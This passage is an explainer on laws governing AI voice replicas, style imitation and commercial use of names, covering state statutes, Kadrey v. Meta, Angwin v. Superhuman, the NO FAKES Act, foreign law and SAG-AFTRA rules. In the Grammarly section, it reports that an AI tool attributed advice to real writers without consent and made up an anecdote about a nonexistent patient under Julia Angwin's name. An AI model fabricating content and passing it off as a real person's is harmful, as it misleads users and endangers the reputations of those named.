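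Other lawsuits may show how far the distinction between inputs and outputs extends. Book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI systems. Both companies have asked federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reported that the musician Jason Isbell and several others have brought a proposed class action against the AI music company Suno. They object to Suno's outputs because a user can type in an artist's name and get songs and cover art that evoke that artist. In November, *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reported that a judge had let their case continue.

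### What the newer state laws add

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, avoids the problem Midler had with California's statute because it defines a voice as a sound readily identifiable with a particular person, whether actual or simulated. It protects everyone, famous or not, and a record company can sue on behalf of a musician under exclusive contract. The Act also covers companies that supply software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. That would probably include an unauthorised Hester Lind voice generator. A general cloning service could argue that most of its customers copy only their own voices or have permission.

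California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, deals with consent that a performer signed away too broadly. It makes a replica clause in a contract unenforceable if three conditions all hold:

- The clause allows a replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
- The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union agreement that covers replicas.

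Suppose Lind, without a lawyer or a union agreement, signs a contract that lets a publisher use a replica of her voice "in any media, for any purpose". Under AB 2602, California would not enforce that clause against her, though the rest of the contract would stand. She would probably be bound by a clause that named three sequels for the replica to narrate, even without a lawyer, or by the broad wording if her lawyer had negotiated it and the contract set out the terms clearly. AB 2602 does not set a minimum fee in either case. It also does not cover a clause like the one at Findaway Voices, which only allows a company to train a general model on her recordings.

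New York applies nearly the same test to replica contracts, also since January 2025. In both states, a company cannot rely on a clause that fails the test as proof of the performer's consent, so she could bring a right of publicity claim if it uses the replica. Neither state penalizes the company for writing the clause.

Under California's AB 1836, anyone who uses a replica of a dead personality in a film or sound recording without consent from the rights holders, often the heirs, owes at least $10,000. The protection lasts 70 years after death and has exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries. It covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it through their death, so it is of little use to the families of most working performers.

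New York has also passed a law about synthetic performers, which resemble no identifiable person. Since June 2026, advertisers that know an advertisement contains a synthetic performer have had to disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law does not require anyone's consent or any payment to human performers. It exempts audio advertisements, so a radio commercial can use a synthetic narrator without telling listeners.

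### Who is left out

These laws do little for people whose recordings only help to train a general model, or for narrators who lose work to an invented voice. Even someone whose voice is cloned may have no claim if listeners would not recognise the speaker. That could be a problem for people who record telephone menus or training videos, since few of the many people who hear their voices could identify them.

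Protection also depends on where the performer lives and where the company uses the copy. In a state without a replica statute, a narrator has to rely on older publicity law, which does not protect voices in every state. The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Until Congress passes such a law, a narrator may have to find out which state's law applies before she knows whether she has a claim. In New York, she may have only a year to sue.

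Replica laws cover voices and visual likenesses, so they do not help a novelist whose prose a model imitates or an engineer whose way of reviewing code ends up in an agent's instructions. Both may still have rights in their names. The journalist Julia Angwin is relying on rights of this kind in her suit against Superhuman, the company that makes Grammarly.

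## Can writers and artists object to the use of their style or their name?

Writers and artists in the United States generally cannot stop a person or machine from working in their style, but they can often stop a company from selling a product under their name. Some authors are also challenging imitation indirectly, by arguing that an AI company had no right to copy their books for training if the resulting model competes with them.

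### Where imitation becomes copying

Copyright protects what a writer put into a particular work, such as its sentences, characters and detailed plot. The Copyright Act excludes ideas, concepts and methods, and courts generally treat style the same way. Copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, so if it covered style, the first person to write clipped, cynical detective fiction could have kept everyone else out of the genre for most of a century.

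Suppose a novelist opens a chapter with "The ferry was late. Marrick had buried two wives and a dog on that island, and had been late for all three." A model writes "The train was early. Dunn had sold four houses in that town, and had lost money on all four." It has borrowed her short opening sentence, her counting and her sour joke, and she has no claim. Now suppose the model keeps Marrick, the island and the burials, and has him meet the same ferryman, find the same letter and quarrel with the same daughter in the same order. Then it has probably copied her chapter, even if it reworded every sentence.

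Judges decide case by case how much of a work's detail others may copy. In October 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, let authors pursue a claim that a ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones* infringed the novel's copyright. He thought a jury could find that the summary took enough of the plot and characters to infringe, although it was far shorter than the book.

In 1987, a court found that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed the copyright in a *New Yorker* cover by Saul Steinberg. The cover shows a few Manhattan blocks as large and the rest of the world as small, and the poster made the same joke in a similar style. Anyone may draw a map that makes fun of New Yorkers' sense of geography, but the poster also copied details of Steinberg's buildings, down to the windows. The judge counted the similar style as evidence of copying, so style can support a claim,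 though it is not enough by itself.

### Why the Copyright Office left style out

When the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas in 2024, many artists wanted it to cover style too. They worried that anyone could type an artist's name into an image generator and get unlimited pictures in that artist's style. The Office took the harm seriously but did not recommend protecting style.

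One reason was that existing law helps in some cases. An artist can sue for copyright infringement if an output copies protected parts of a particular picture, or for unfair competition if someone passes the output off as hers. The Office also saw policy reasons not to create property-like rights in style. Artists learn by borrowing from one another, and such rights would restrict human beginners as well as image generators. The Office was willing to reconsider if existing protections proved inadequate. It also left open whether training a model on an artist's work to imitate her could infringe copyright.

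### The market dilution argument

Training a model on books involves copying them whole. In the United States, doing this without permission is lawful only if it is fair use, an exception that judges apply by weighing four factors, including the effect on the market for the original work. A copy that people read instead of the original clearly harms that market. According to the market dilution theory, judges should also count the harm from large numbers of new books that copy nothing but compete for the same readers.

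An author could lose money this way without losing any readers. For example, a subscription service might divide $1 million a month among authors according to pages read. If subscribers read 100 million pages, each page earns one cent, and an author with 500,000 pages gets $5,000. If subscribers also read 25 million pages of AI-generated books and the pool stays the same, each page earns 0.8 cents and she gets $4,000.

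The Copyright Office endorsed the theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, which courts do not have to follow. It called this "uncharted territory" but noted that the statute refers to any effect on the potential market. The Office reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances the model learned from. It added that imitating an author's style could harm the market for her work even though she does not own the style.

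The following month, Judge Vince Chhabria took a similar view in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. An expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any of the books. Chhabria thought market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence. He expected it to matter more for typical romance or spy novels than for news, since a model cannot report on events it has no information about. He also doubted that famous novelists would lose many sales, and worried more that the next Agatha Christie would never get noticed.

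Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had barely argued market dilution and had no meaningful evidence of it. He said his ruling covered only these thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected the theory in a case against Anthropic, which later settled claims over its pirated copies. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Neither decision binds other judges.

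Chhabria is right about the difference in scale, but market dilution fits poorly with the rest of copyright law. Someone who reads every romance on the bestseller list and then writes a better one may take sales from all of them. The law allows this because the new book uses nothing that the other authors own. If judges count the same kind of loss against an AI company, authors gain some of the control over style and genre that copyright otherwise denies them. Supporters of the theory can reply that the AI company copied whole books and needs a legal defense for doing so, while the human novelist did not. But each author would have to show that copying her own books made a difference, and a model trained on a million others could probably write a passable romance without them.

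This would be much easier to show if a company had fine-tuned a model on one novelist's complete works. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models this way, and readers preferred the resulting imitations to those by trained writers. The theory seems most likely to succeed in such a case, though the novelist would still need evidence that the imitations had reduced her sales or were likely to.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

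Expert Review used writers' names but hardly imitated their style. Grammarly, a writing assistant with about 40 million daily users, launched the tool in August 2025 as part of a $12-a-month subscription. Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how it worked. When a subscriber submitted a draft, the software displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then one such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared beside the draft under an expert's name. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button that inserted sample text.

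The experts whose names Grammarly used for its AI reviewers included Stephen King, the late Carl Sagan and the technology journalist Newton. Newton's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* reports that subscribers could not choose their reviewer. Shishir Mehrotra, who runs Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, said in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that the names came from popular language models.

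Much of the advice was generic. The tool suggested that Newton open with sensory imagery, and attributed the suggestion to John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. *Sloppelgängers*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, reports that the author Benjamin Dreyer received tips under King's name for meaningless placeholder text. Other advice could have done damage. Under Angwin's name, the tool proposed replacing the factual opening of an investigative article with an anecdote about a patient called Laura, whom it had made up. Publishing an invented anecdote could end a journalist's career, and Angwin feared for hers.

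Most of the experts seem to have learned about the tool only in March 2026, when Wired and The Verge reported on it. Grammarly first let people opt out by email. The television critic Ryan (2026), in *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, objected to having to take time away from her own work to tell the company that this was wrong. On 11 March Superhuman announced it was disabling the tool, and Angwin sued later that day.

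Other companies had already built something similar with consent. The philosopher John Kaag told Times Higher Education that he had recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind, whose chatbot quotes him to readers under a contract. Mehrotra now wants experts to build their own agents for Superhuman's store, where creators keep 70% of the revenue. *Sloppelgängers* criticizes this plan for offering more work to the people whose names Superhuman used for free.

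### Angwin v. Superhuman

Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, a group she believes includes at least several hundred people. She is suing under California's right of publicity, through both the judge-made rule and section 3344. She also relies on sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which the voice actors used against Lovo. Her fourth claim, unjust enrichment, is a fallback that would make Superhuman give up what it earned from the names. She does not claim copyright infringement.

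Under California's judge-made rule, Angwin must show that Superhuman used her identity to its advantage, without her consent, and injured her by doing so. Authors Alliance's *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law* (2026) argues that she has a good chance of success. The tool used her real name and professional reputation in a paid product, and the injury could be damage to her reputation or the fee she never received.

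Mehrotra told The Verge that the claims are "without merit" because the tool attributed ideas to writers and did not impersonate them. He said each suggestion linked to the work that inspired it, and notices at the top and bottom of the panel denied any relationship with the writers. Newton found a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page and thought the design was highly misleading.

Even a prominent disclaimer might not help Superhuman much. The right of publicity covers commercial use of a name whether or not it misleads anyone, so Angwin could win even if every subscriber knew she had not written the comments.

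The attribution argument also assumes that the ideas came from the writers. Nilay Patel, who interviewed Mehrotra for The Verge, read out a suggestion the tool had made under his name and said he had never given advice like it in more than 15 years as an editor. Mehrotra agreed that you can't tell how someone edits by reading their published work. If that is true, the tool was crediting people with advice without good evidence that they would give it.

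Superhuman could also argue that the First Amendment protects the tool. News reports and criticism can name people without permission, even in a newspaper that charges readers. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) explains that California courts also protect uses that add "significant creative elements" to a person's identity. New York does not apply that test. Superhuman would have difficulty presenting a list of editing tips as news about Angwin or creative commentary on her.

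Another AI company, NeoCortext, has already failed to end a publicity suit early. Kyland Young, a reality television contestant, sued over the use of his likeness in its app Reface, which lets users swap faces with celebrities in images and videos. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2023, according to Knowing Machines. Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) reports that the Ninth Circuit affirmed the judge's refusal to strike the suit under a California law against suits that target speech. Neither court decided whether the app had violated Young's rights.

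Superhuman may have a better argument about what it knew. Section 3344 applies only to someone who "knowingly" uses another person's name. If a language model picked the names while the tool was running, Superhuman might say it did not know Angwin's was among them. That argument would be harder to make about the days after journalists published the names. In New York, Angwin needs to prove knowledge only to get exemplary damages, which are added to compensation to punish the company.

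Angwin may also have trouble keeping her nationwide class together. Schneider notes that most courts apply the law of the state where the person whose name was used lives, so a judge might not let a journalist in Texas rely on California law, even though Superhuman is based in California. Angwin has proposed a separate subclass for New York residents, which would avoid this problem.

The amount at stake is uncertain as well. Section 3344 allows each person to recover the greater of her actual losses or $750, plus any profits attributable to the use of her name. For 500 people, the minimum would be $375,000. Angwin alleges that Superhuman earned millions from subscriptions that included Expert Review. But the tool was one of about a dozen in the subscription, and Mehrotra says very few people used it. Much of any award would therefore depend on how much of the $12 subscription price a court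 attributes to the names.

Judge John G. Koeltl, who has the case in New York, does not seem to have ruled on these claims yet. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no coverage after the filing.

### With or without the author's name

An author's legal position depends heavily on who brings her name into the product. If a company fine-tunes a romance generator on one novelist's books and never mentions her, she could sue over any output that copies her characters or passages. Otherwise, her best claim is that the company copied her books for training. If the company argued fair use, she could respond that the generator's output dilutes the market for her books.

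The right of publicity would probably not help this novelist, because readers may not recognise whose style they are reading. A claim might still succeed, since California courts interpret "identity" broadly. Authors Alliance cites a case against Samsung in which a robot dressed to look like the game-show host Vanna White was enough to evoke her identity. Schneider warns companies that imitating a recognisable writing style may be risky even if they don't use the writer's name. But few prose styles point to one person as clearly as that robot did, and a court that protected a style would create much the same right that copyright law withholds.

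A general chatbot might imitate the novelist only when a user types her name. She could make the same copyright claims, but she would find it harder to show that her books made a difference to a model trained on so many others. The company could respond to a publicity claim by saying that the user supplied the name and that the company only sells a general tool. Newton points out that a chatbot will "edit this the way Casey Newton would" without permission, payment or even a disclaimer. A judge has let Jason Isbell's similar suit against Suno continue, so companies cannot count on courts to hold only the user responsible. The novelist would have a stronger claim against a user who sold the result under her name.

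The right of publicity applies most directly when a company offers a person's name as a feature, as Grammarly did. The quality of the imitation does not matter. Copyright is of little use here because generic editing tips copy nothing from anyone's books.

Companies therefore have a legal incentive to imitate writers without naming them. Superhuman could have avoided most of Angwin's claims by removing the names and selling the same advice. The writers would have kept control of their names but still received no fee for whatever the models had learned from their work. Newton thinks this invisible use of writers' work is the bigger problem.

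Authors Alliance argues that Angwin's case shows that existing law is adequate, and warns that broad new laws could do more harm than good. The argument is persuasive for names, at least in states with strong publicity laws. Angwin wants a federal right of publicity, but it would probably do little for a novelist whose style a company imitates without using her name.

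## What would the NO FAKES Act and laws in other countries change?

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Like the state replica laws, it would not cover writing style or the training of general models.

Members of Congress have introduced the NO FAKES Act four times in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The latest version, S. 4591, dates from May 2026. Donaldson (2026) reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously, by voice vote, on 18 June. On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked the request, although he had voted for the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature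 bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Senate could still pass the bill by an ordinary vote. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fifth time.

### What counts as a replica

The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers performances the person never gave and real performances altered so much that their fundamental character has changed. A human soundalike, such as the one in Bette Midler's case, would fall outside it.

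The person does not have to be famous or to have ever sold a performance. But Lind could have trouble showing that she is recognisable, as she could under state law, and the bill does not settle whether recognition by her regular listeners is enough.

The committee also added a defence for accidental likeness. A company that releases an invented voice is not liable if the resemblance to a real person is "purely coincidental" and the person either has no public recognition or has a voice without commercial value. Lind's voice has commercial value, since publishers pay for it, but a court might well find that she lacks public recognition, which would be enough. Companies could therefore use the defence against many working narrators, though not against stars. A company that had cloned Lind on purpose could not use it.

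### Licences, and what happens after death

Lind could license her voice under the bill but could not sell the right itself while she was alive, and her creditors could not take it if she went bankrupt. A licence would be valid only if it met three conditions:

- It lasts no more than ten years.
- Lind signs it herself, in writing.
- It describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.

Unlike California's AB 2602, the NO FAKES Act would make no exception for vague clauses that the performer's lawyer negotiated, though it would exempt licences under union agreements that deal with replicas. For children, a licence could last at most five years, would end when the child turned 18 and would need a court's approval.

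The bill sets no minimum fee. When a licence ran out, the publisher would have to stop making new recordings with Lind's replica, but it could keep selling the old ones if the licence had allowed that. The bill also exempts any use covered by a contract signed before its enactment. If Lind gave a publisher broad replica rights in 2025, the new limits would not apply to them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the bill's restrictions on licensing are too weak to protect performers who license their likeness to a film studio or record label, Complete Music Update (2026) reported. The bill's text gives some support to this view, because a company that acquires the right to authorise replicas through a licence also becomes a "right holder" and can then grant permission itself within the licence's terms. A narrator who needs the booking may sign whatever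 the publisher offers. Still, a ten-year limit is better for her than the perpetual licence that a publisher can ask for in many states today.

After Lind's death, the right would pass to her heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after her death, if they showed authorised public use of her voice in the two years before each renewal. This test is easy to meet because an old recording still on sale counts as use. As long as one of her forty audiobooks was on sale, Lind's heirs could keep renewing by filing a notice with the Copyright Office.

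### Who would be liable, and for how much

Someone who made a replica of Lind's voice available to the public would violate the bill if they knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out, but cloning the voice and listening to the result at home would not be a violation.

Toolmakers would be liable in narrower circumstances. A product would break the rules if its maker designed it mainly to replicate specific people without permission, if the maker marketed it for that purpose, or if it had little other commercial use. Tennessee's ELVIS Act has a similar rule, but the federal bill expressly protects general cloning services, even if a customer uses one to copy Lind. That protection may help explain why OpenAI appears with the Recording Academy and SAG-AFTRA on the list of supporters published by the office of Rep. Salazar, a House sponsor of the bill.

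A publisher that knowingly released three thrillers read by an unauthorised clone of Lind would owe her at least $25,000 for each, or $75,000 in all. She could instead claim her losses plus the publisher's profits from the clone, if that came to more. An individual who did the same would owe at least $5,000 a work. In both cases the defendant would also pay her legal fees. Both minimums are far above California's $750. Lind would have three years to sue from when she discovered the clone, or should have, which is more generous than New York's limit.

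Lind might get nothing from a publisher that honestly believed its supplier's assurance that she had agreed. The bill excuses a company that is not an online service if it removes the replica as soon as it can after learning that the person had not agreed. Lind would then have to seek compensation for her three lost bookings from the supplier.

Her publishers might also be able to sue. The bill lets record companies bring claims over replicas of their artists, but it defines a "sound recording artist" as anyone who performs in sound recordings for a living. Read literally, that definition includes audiobook narrators, so a company with an exclusive licence to distribute just one of Lind's books could sue over a clone of her voice. The bill has no rule for how she and the company would share the money.

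### News, parody and labels

The bill exempts replicas in news reports, documentaries and biographical works, and in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody. In a news report, the replica must be the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. A documentary loses its exemption if it creates the false impression that the person took part. None of the exemptions applies to sexually explicit material.

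A comedian who made Lind's clone read a washing machine manual to mock the solemn style of literary audiobooks would probably be safe from liability. A publisher that used a clone to read a whole novel would not be, even if it labelled the audiobook "AI voice", because the bill expressly rules out disclaimers as a defence.

### How removal would work

Lind would start by sending a notice to the agent the platform registered with the Copyright Office. She would identify the recording and state her good-faith belief that it was unauthorised and that no exemption applied. The platform would have to remove the recording as soon as was "technologically and practically feasible".

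A site built around user uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the recording's digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file to identify that particular material. A new recording made with the same clone would have a different fingerprint, so Lind would need to send another notice. If the uploader was anonymous, she could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify them, though the same power could expose an anonymous satirist.

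A platform that complied with the NO FAKES Act would not be liable. A platform that tried in good faith to comply but failed would owe at least $25,000 per work. A platform that made no such effort would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work.

### Would platforms remove too much?

EFF argues that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" without targeting the real privacy harms of replicas (Trendacosta, *Tell Congress*, 2026). Amy Bos, vice president of the technology trade group NetChoice, similarly objected that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to take down lawful content (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

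The penalties support this. Suppose Lind complains about the comedian's clip, and the platform estimates a 10% chance that a court would not accept it as parody. Taking the clip down costs almost nothing, whereas leaving it up has an expected cost of $2,500 in damages, plus legal fees, which is more than most clips will ever earn. If a platform reasonably believes that a clip is not a digital replica, the bill limits the claim to actual damages. But this limit does not apply if the platform reasonably believes that a replica is parody, which is the judgement platforms would find hardest.

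The paperwork would also be harder for the comedian than for Lind. Lind can sign her notice electronically. To contest it, the comedian must sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary and explain, under penalty of perjury, why the clip is lawful. The platform may then restore the clip but does not have to. If it does, it must wait at least 14 days, by which time a joke about the week's news would be out of date.

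Supporters can point out that the bill would impose no general duty on platforms to search for replicas. Anyone who knowingly misrepresented a material point in a takedown notice would also owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. The penalty should deter some bad notices, though a comedian targeted by one would have to sue to collect.

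The best argument for the NO FAKES Act is that people need harmful replicas removed quickly. More than 16,000 people signed SAG-AFTRA's open letter in favour of the bill, Roll Call reported. Doctors have a different reason to support it. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, warned in the association's *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval* that people are already using AI to impersonate "trusted voices" and promote unproven treatments. An impersonated doctor has probably not lost a performance fee, and the scammer may be impossible to find, so the doctor needs the video removed before a patient acts on it.

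The same procedure would handle the fake doctor and the comedian, and a platform that has to act quickly will not always tell them apart. Cruz objected on the Senate floor because of cases like the comedian's, citing satire from sites such as The Onion and the AI images that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill targeted scams and did not threaten free speech. The exemptions protect satire in court, but few disputes over a short clip would get that far. Congress could reduce the problem without slowing the removal of scams, for example by protecting platforms that reasonably believe a clip is parody and by requiring them to restore it after a valid counter-notice.

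### The effect on state law

The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in "expressive works", which would include audiobooks and films. But it would preserve state statutes and judge-made rules that already covered digital replicas on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and California's replica laws, which took effect one day before the cut-off, would survive. It is less certain that the *Midler* rule would, since a defendant could argue that it did not concern digital replicas until courts applied it to one.

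Lind would therefore have minimum protection in every state and could sometimes choose between state and federal claims. Companies would still face different rules in different places, and Bos complained that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". A state that had not passed a law by January 2025 would lose most of its power to regulate replicas in books and films, but it could still pass laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

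A broader deal could have limited the states further. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing NO FAKES and online safety bills. The negotiators did not reach an agreement, and Blackburn brought NO FAKES to the floor by itself.

### What other countries require

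Most of the measures below require consent, while the EU's AI Act requires only disclosure. None sets a fee in advance. Any money they provide compensates people for uses they never agreed to.

| Measure | Status | What it requires | Money for the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (US) | Bill | Consent | At least $5,000 or $25,000 a work |
| EU AI Act | Law | Disclosure | None |
| Danish likeness right | Proposed in 2025 | Consent | Compensation under general law |
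| Chinese Civil Code | Law | Consent | Damages set by a court |
| Indian personality rights | Court orders | Consent | Rarely any at the interim stage |
| UK passing off | Judge-made law | No misleading the public | Damages if the claim succeeds |

China offers the closest match to Lind's situation. Its Civil Code protects a person's voice much as it protects their portrait. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this to a voice actor who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company owned the copyright in the recordings and passed them to a software firm, which used them to make a text-to-speech voice. The court held that owning the recordings did not give the company the right to let others clone the voice, and ordered the two companies to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. It also held that it was enough for people in the relevant field to recognise the actor from the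 tone, intonation and manner of speaking, a question the American bill leaves open.

The EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach to labels from the American bill. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, including a realistic clone of a real person's voice, must disclose that the content is artificial. This duty is due to start on 2 August 2026. Creative and satirical works need only disclose it in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. A publisher that cloned Lind's voice without asking her could comply by adding a line to the credits, and any fine would go to regulators, not to Lind.

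She might still have a claim under the national law of an EU country. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Bruce Willis's German dubbing actor for using an AI imitation of the actor's voice in two videos. The court based the sum on what a licence would have cost. For a less famous voice, the same method would presumably produce a smaller award.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed going further by amending its copyright act to require consent before anyone published a realistic digital imitation of another person's appearance or voice. The protection would cover ordinary people as well as performers and last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody.

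In India, courts have developed personality rights without a dedicated statute. In 2024, the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against companies whose AI tools could convert any voice into his. Such orders can come quickly and cover many websites at once, but they mostly stop the use and leave damages for a trial that may never happen. Most have gone to film stars and famous singers, so it is hard to know how a little-known narrator would fare.

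Britain has no general right of publicity. Performers rely mainly on data protection law and on passing off, a claim against a business that misleads the public into thinking someone has endorsed or supplied its product. Rihanna won such a case in 2015 over T-shirts with her photograph on them. Lind would have to prove that she had a reputation among buyers and that they had been misled, and a clear "AI voice" label might defeat her claim. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether performers needed stronger protection against digital replicas.

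## What does the SAG-AFTRA film and television contract require?

SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract requires producers to get a performer's consent before they use a digital replica of her to create a performance she never gave. They usually have to pay her too, often for the number of days she would have worked in person. The contract goes further than the state replica laws, which set no fee for a use the performer has agreed to, but it binds only producers who have signed it.

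SAG-AFTRA bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. The two sides agreed their first detailed rules on replicas in 2023, after a deadlock over AI helped cause a strike. A new agreement builds on those rules and runs until 30 June 2030. Members ratified it on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% in favour, on a turnout of just over 19%, as Fuster reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* (2026).

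### Replicas and consent under the 2023 rules

Suppose Hester Lind also acts, and a studio hires her for one day to play a radio presenter in a feature film. If the studio scans her and puts the result into scenes she never performed, it has made an "employment-based digital replica" under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement that contains the rules. If she has no job on the film and a recognisable replica of her plays a character in it, the replica is "independently created", even if she made it herself and licensed it to the producer. Extras have a separate category, the "background actor digital replica", with much weaker rights to pay.

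The studio must tell Lind about a scan at least 48 hours ahead, or when it hires her if that is later. She has to sign or initial her consent separately, so the studio cannot rely on a sentence in its standard terms. The studio also needs her consent to use the replica in new material, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". A clause saying "the presenter reads two more news bulletins during the storm" would probably be specific enough, but one allowing use "as the story requires" probably would not.

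The studio can ask for this consent in the contract that gives Lind the part, but it cannot use that contract to get her consent to replicas in its other films. For those, it must ask her once it has a particular use in mind and negotiate a separate payment. The exception is a set of films the studio has already identified, such as a trilogy, but Lind's early consent counts for a later film only if she also has a job on it or has died before production starts.

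A performer's consent to a particular use continues after her death unless she limited it. If she never consented, the studio must ask whoever controls her rights. If the studio cannot find that person, it must ask the union.

Studios routinely alter footage after filming, and the 2023 rules did not restrict most of these changes. A studio needs no new consent if the scene stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It also needs none for changes made for purposes such as noise reduction, continuity or a film's age rating, or to replace dialogue about a plane crash in the version it sells to airlines. The rules also allowed studios to alter an actor's voice and lips so that she appeared to speak another language.

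### What changed in 2026

The 2026 agreement narrows the meaning of "scripted". Suppose Lind films a scene in which the presenter refuses a bribe, and the studio later rewrites the scene so that she takes it. Under the old wording, the studio could have argued that the altered scene was "scripted" because it matched the latest script. According to the Association of Talent Agents, only a script that Lind received by the last day she performed the scene now counts. The studio would therefore need her consent to show the presenter taking the bribe.

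The agreement also settles how to classify replicas made without a scan. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the performer's "physical participation", while an independently created replica was one of somebody with no job on the film. A replica of Lind built from the film's own footage arguably fitted neither definition. The union took a broader view and told members in 2024 that any replica first created in connection with a particular film was employment-based. The new agreement adopts that result, so Lind has the same rights whether or not anyone scanned her.

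Actors also gain control over the use of their replicas for dubbing, but only in films that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. If a studio shoots Lind's film in the spring of 2027, it can still use her replica to dub her lines into Spanish without asking her.

During a strike, producers may no longer use a replica if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. They can still make edits that need no consent. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the performer had consented beforehand, so a studio with enough consents might have been able to finish a film while its cast was on strike.

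Other new duties apply after filming. Producers must limit access to the replica to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent copying. If a studio sells Lind's replica, it remains responsible for the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts those obligations in writing, including arbitration. This is a sensible answer to the problem the voice actors faced when Lovo went bankrupt, because it prevents a studio from escaping its obligations by transferring a replica to a company with no money.

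The 2026 agreement also bars producers from using audition recordings for anything but casting. Some voice actors in the PRAC3 study said they had heard their auditions in finished productions. An actor in that position would now have a specific rule to rely on.

### Three days of work, under each type of replica

From 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027, the minimum daily rate is $1,283 for a performer and $231 for an extra, according to AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). In this example, a studio uses Lind's replica for scenes that would have taken her three days. The table applies the current rates to both sets of rules so that the annual pay rise doesn't affect the comparison. The first five rows assume that she is a principal performer paid the minimum, and the other rows assume that the studio hired her as an extra.

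| Replica and use | 2023 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-based, scanned, same film | $3,849 | $3,849 |
| Employment-based, made from footage, same film | Open to dispute | $3,849 |
| Employment-based, another film | At least $1,283 | At least $1,283 |
| Independently created | No minimum | At least $1,283 |
| Any of the above, performer on a high-paid "Schedule F" deal | Usually negotiated | Usually negotiated |
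| Extra, used as an extra in the same film | No additional pay | No additional pay |
| Extra, used in a principal role in the same film | $3,849 | $3,849 |
| Extra, used in another film | At least $231 | At least $231 |

The $3,849 is three times the daily rate. If Lind normally earned more than the minimum, the studio would have to use her own rate. She would also receive any residuals she would have earned by playing the scenes herself. Residuals are the further payments performers get when a film reaches markets such as television. On top of her pay, the studio would owe about $847 in pension and health contributions, at the 22% rate given in SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026).

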